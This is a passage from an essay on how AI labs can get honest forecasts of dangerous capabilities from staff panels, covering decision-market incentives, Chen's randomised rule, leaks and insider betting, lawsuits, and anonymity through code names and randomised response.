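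This also gives people who care about their scores a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.05 on other questions and believes the chance is 14%. If they say so and the run goes ahead, they expect to score 0.12, which would worsen their average. If they say 16% instead, and this pushes the forecast above a 15% threshold and cancels the run, the lab will void the question and their average will stay at 0.05.

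Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, where traders bet on the result of each option and the organiser chooses the option with the best forecast. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) showed that these traders can profit by misleading the organiser.

Suppose a lab will train either model X or model Y, whichever has the lower forecast chance of crossing a dangerous threshold. The market forecast is 20% for X and 50% for Y. The last trader agrees with the forecast for X but believes Y's chance is 30%. The lab rewards the trader for improving the Brier score of the forecast for the model it trains, and voids the other forecast.

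If the trader honestly moves Y to 30%, the lab still trains X, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't changed the forecast for X. But if they also push X up to 35%, the lab instead trains Y, the model they consider more dangerous. The false forecast for X is then void, so the trader loses nothing on it, and they earn an expected (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 for correcting Y.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The lab has to choose at random, giving every option some chance, however small, and divide each reward or penalty by the chance of the option it chooses. Suppose it has a 99% chance of training the model with the lower forecast and a 1% chance of training the other. Rewards and penalties for forecasts about the other model are then multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets how rarely they apply.

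| The trader's forecasts | Model the lab favours | Expected reward if it always trains that model | Expected reward under Chen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: X 20%, Y 30% | X | 0 | 0.04 |
| Misleading: X 35%, Y 30% | Y | 0.04 | 0.0175 |

Under Chen's rule, the false forecast for X reduces the trader's expected payoff by (0.35 − 0.20)² = 0.0225, so the trader does best by forecasting honestly. Chen and colleagues also proved that the organiser can guarantee this only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

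No lab should follow this rule for its most dangerous decisions. To keep its forecasters honest, it would have to release one in every hundred models that they thought could help someone build a biological weapon. Randomising is more reasonable for minor choices, such as which of two partly trained models to test next in a sandbox. For major ones, the lab can pay panel members a flat fee and score them only on related questions whose answers will be known whatever it decides. For example, a panel that gives a forecast for the cancelled run could also forecast how the existing model will do on the same tasks next month, and be scored only on that.

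### Leaks, bets and lawsuits

A forecast can be valuable to competitors, investors and gamblers, and more people see it if more people help make it. If each person who knows a forecast has a 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 8% with eight people and 87% with 200. A lab can reduce the risk by asking many people separately and showing the combined forecast to only a few. Prediction markets are less suitable for secret forecasts because every trader sees the price.

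Employees can also use what they know to bet on outside markets. *OpenAI Fires an Employee Over Prediction Market Insider Trading* (Wired, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed someone for using confidential information on markets such as Polymarket. A bet could also corrupt an internal forecast, because an employee who stands to win $10,000 if a model comes out by the end of the month has a reason to tell the panel that the model is safe. Labs should therefore forbid panel members from betting on related events, including through friends.

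Written forecasts can end up in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

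If public warnings can support a lawsuit, a memo in which eight employees put the chance of a dangerous ability at 20% might too. Employees who expect a judge to read their answers may choose a lower number, or write "low" instead of a number. Company lawyers may prefer a meeting where nobody records individual estimates. That could help explain why labs favour leadership deliberation, but it is not evidence that deliberation produces better forecasts. Having no record could also hurt a lab that later has to prove it took the danger seriously.

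### Remedies for staff and leaders

Most of these problems affect leaders too, and some affect them more. Chief executives and founders usually hold far more shares than engineers do, and they have made public promises about when their next model will arrive. The lawsuit quotes leaders, not their staff. Leaders can also cancel a run that would have tested their own forecast. Concern about staff bias is therefore a reason to improve the procedure, but not to hand the forecast to executives.

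| Problem | Does it affect leaders? | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of angering a manager | Less, though they answer to a board and investors | Anonymous answers that an outsider collects |
| Answer options that are too broad | Yes, and more so if they give no number | Any probability from 0% to 100% |
| Follow-ups only with people who give alarming answers | Yes, if colleagues press only the dissenters | The same clarifying questions for everyone |
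| Shares and career interests | Yes, often more strongly | Median rule and some members without shares |
| Honest mistakes about their own work | Yes | Randomised trials and a scored record |
| Forecasts that the lab's decision makes void | Yes, and they control the decision | Scores on related questions that will resolve anyway |
| Leaks, bets and lawsuits | Yes | Few readers and a ban on betting |

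If nobody knows who wrote an answer, the lab can't score that person's record or ask what they meant. An outsider, such as an embedded evaluator, can give each employee a permanent code name and keep the list that matches code names to employees. The outsider can then score everyone, ask them all questions and pass on their reasons without their names. Employees have to trust that the lab can't demand the list, so the lab should give up that right in writing before the first survey.

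Code names protect people less in a small group. If only one of 16 respondents works on chips, a comment about chips identifies its writer. A larger survey can use randomised response, which hides individual answers even from the person who collects them. For a yes-or-no question such as "Do you think the chance is above 15%?", each employee privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they believe, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person. If 65% of answers are "yes", about 50 points come from employees who got heads. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of staff would truthfully answer "yes".

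The coin adds a lot of random error. With 200 respondents, the 30% estimate would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful. With 16, it would typically be off by about 24 points, so a lab with a small panel has to rely on an outsider whom its staff trust.
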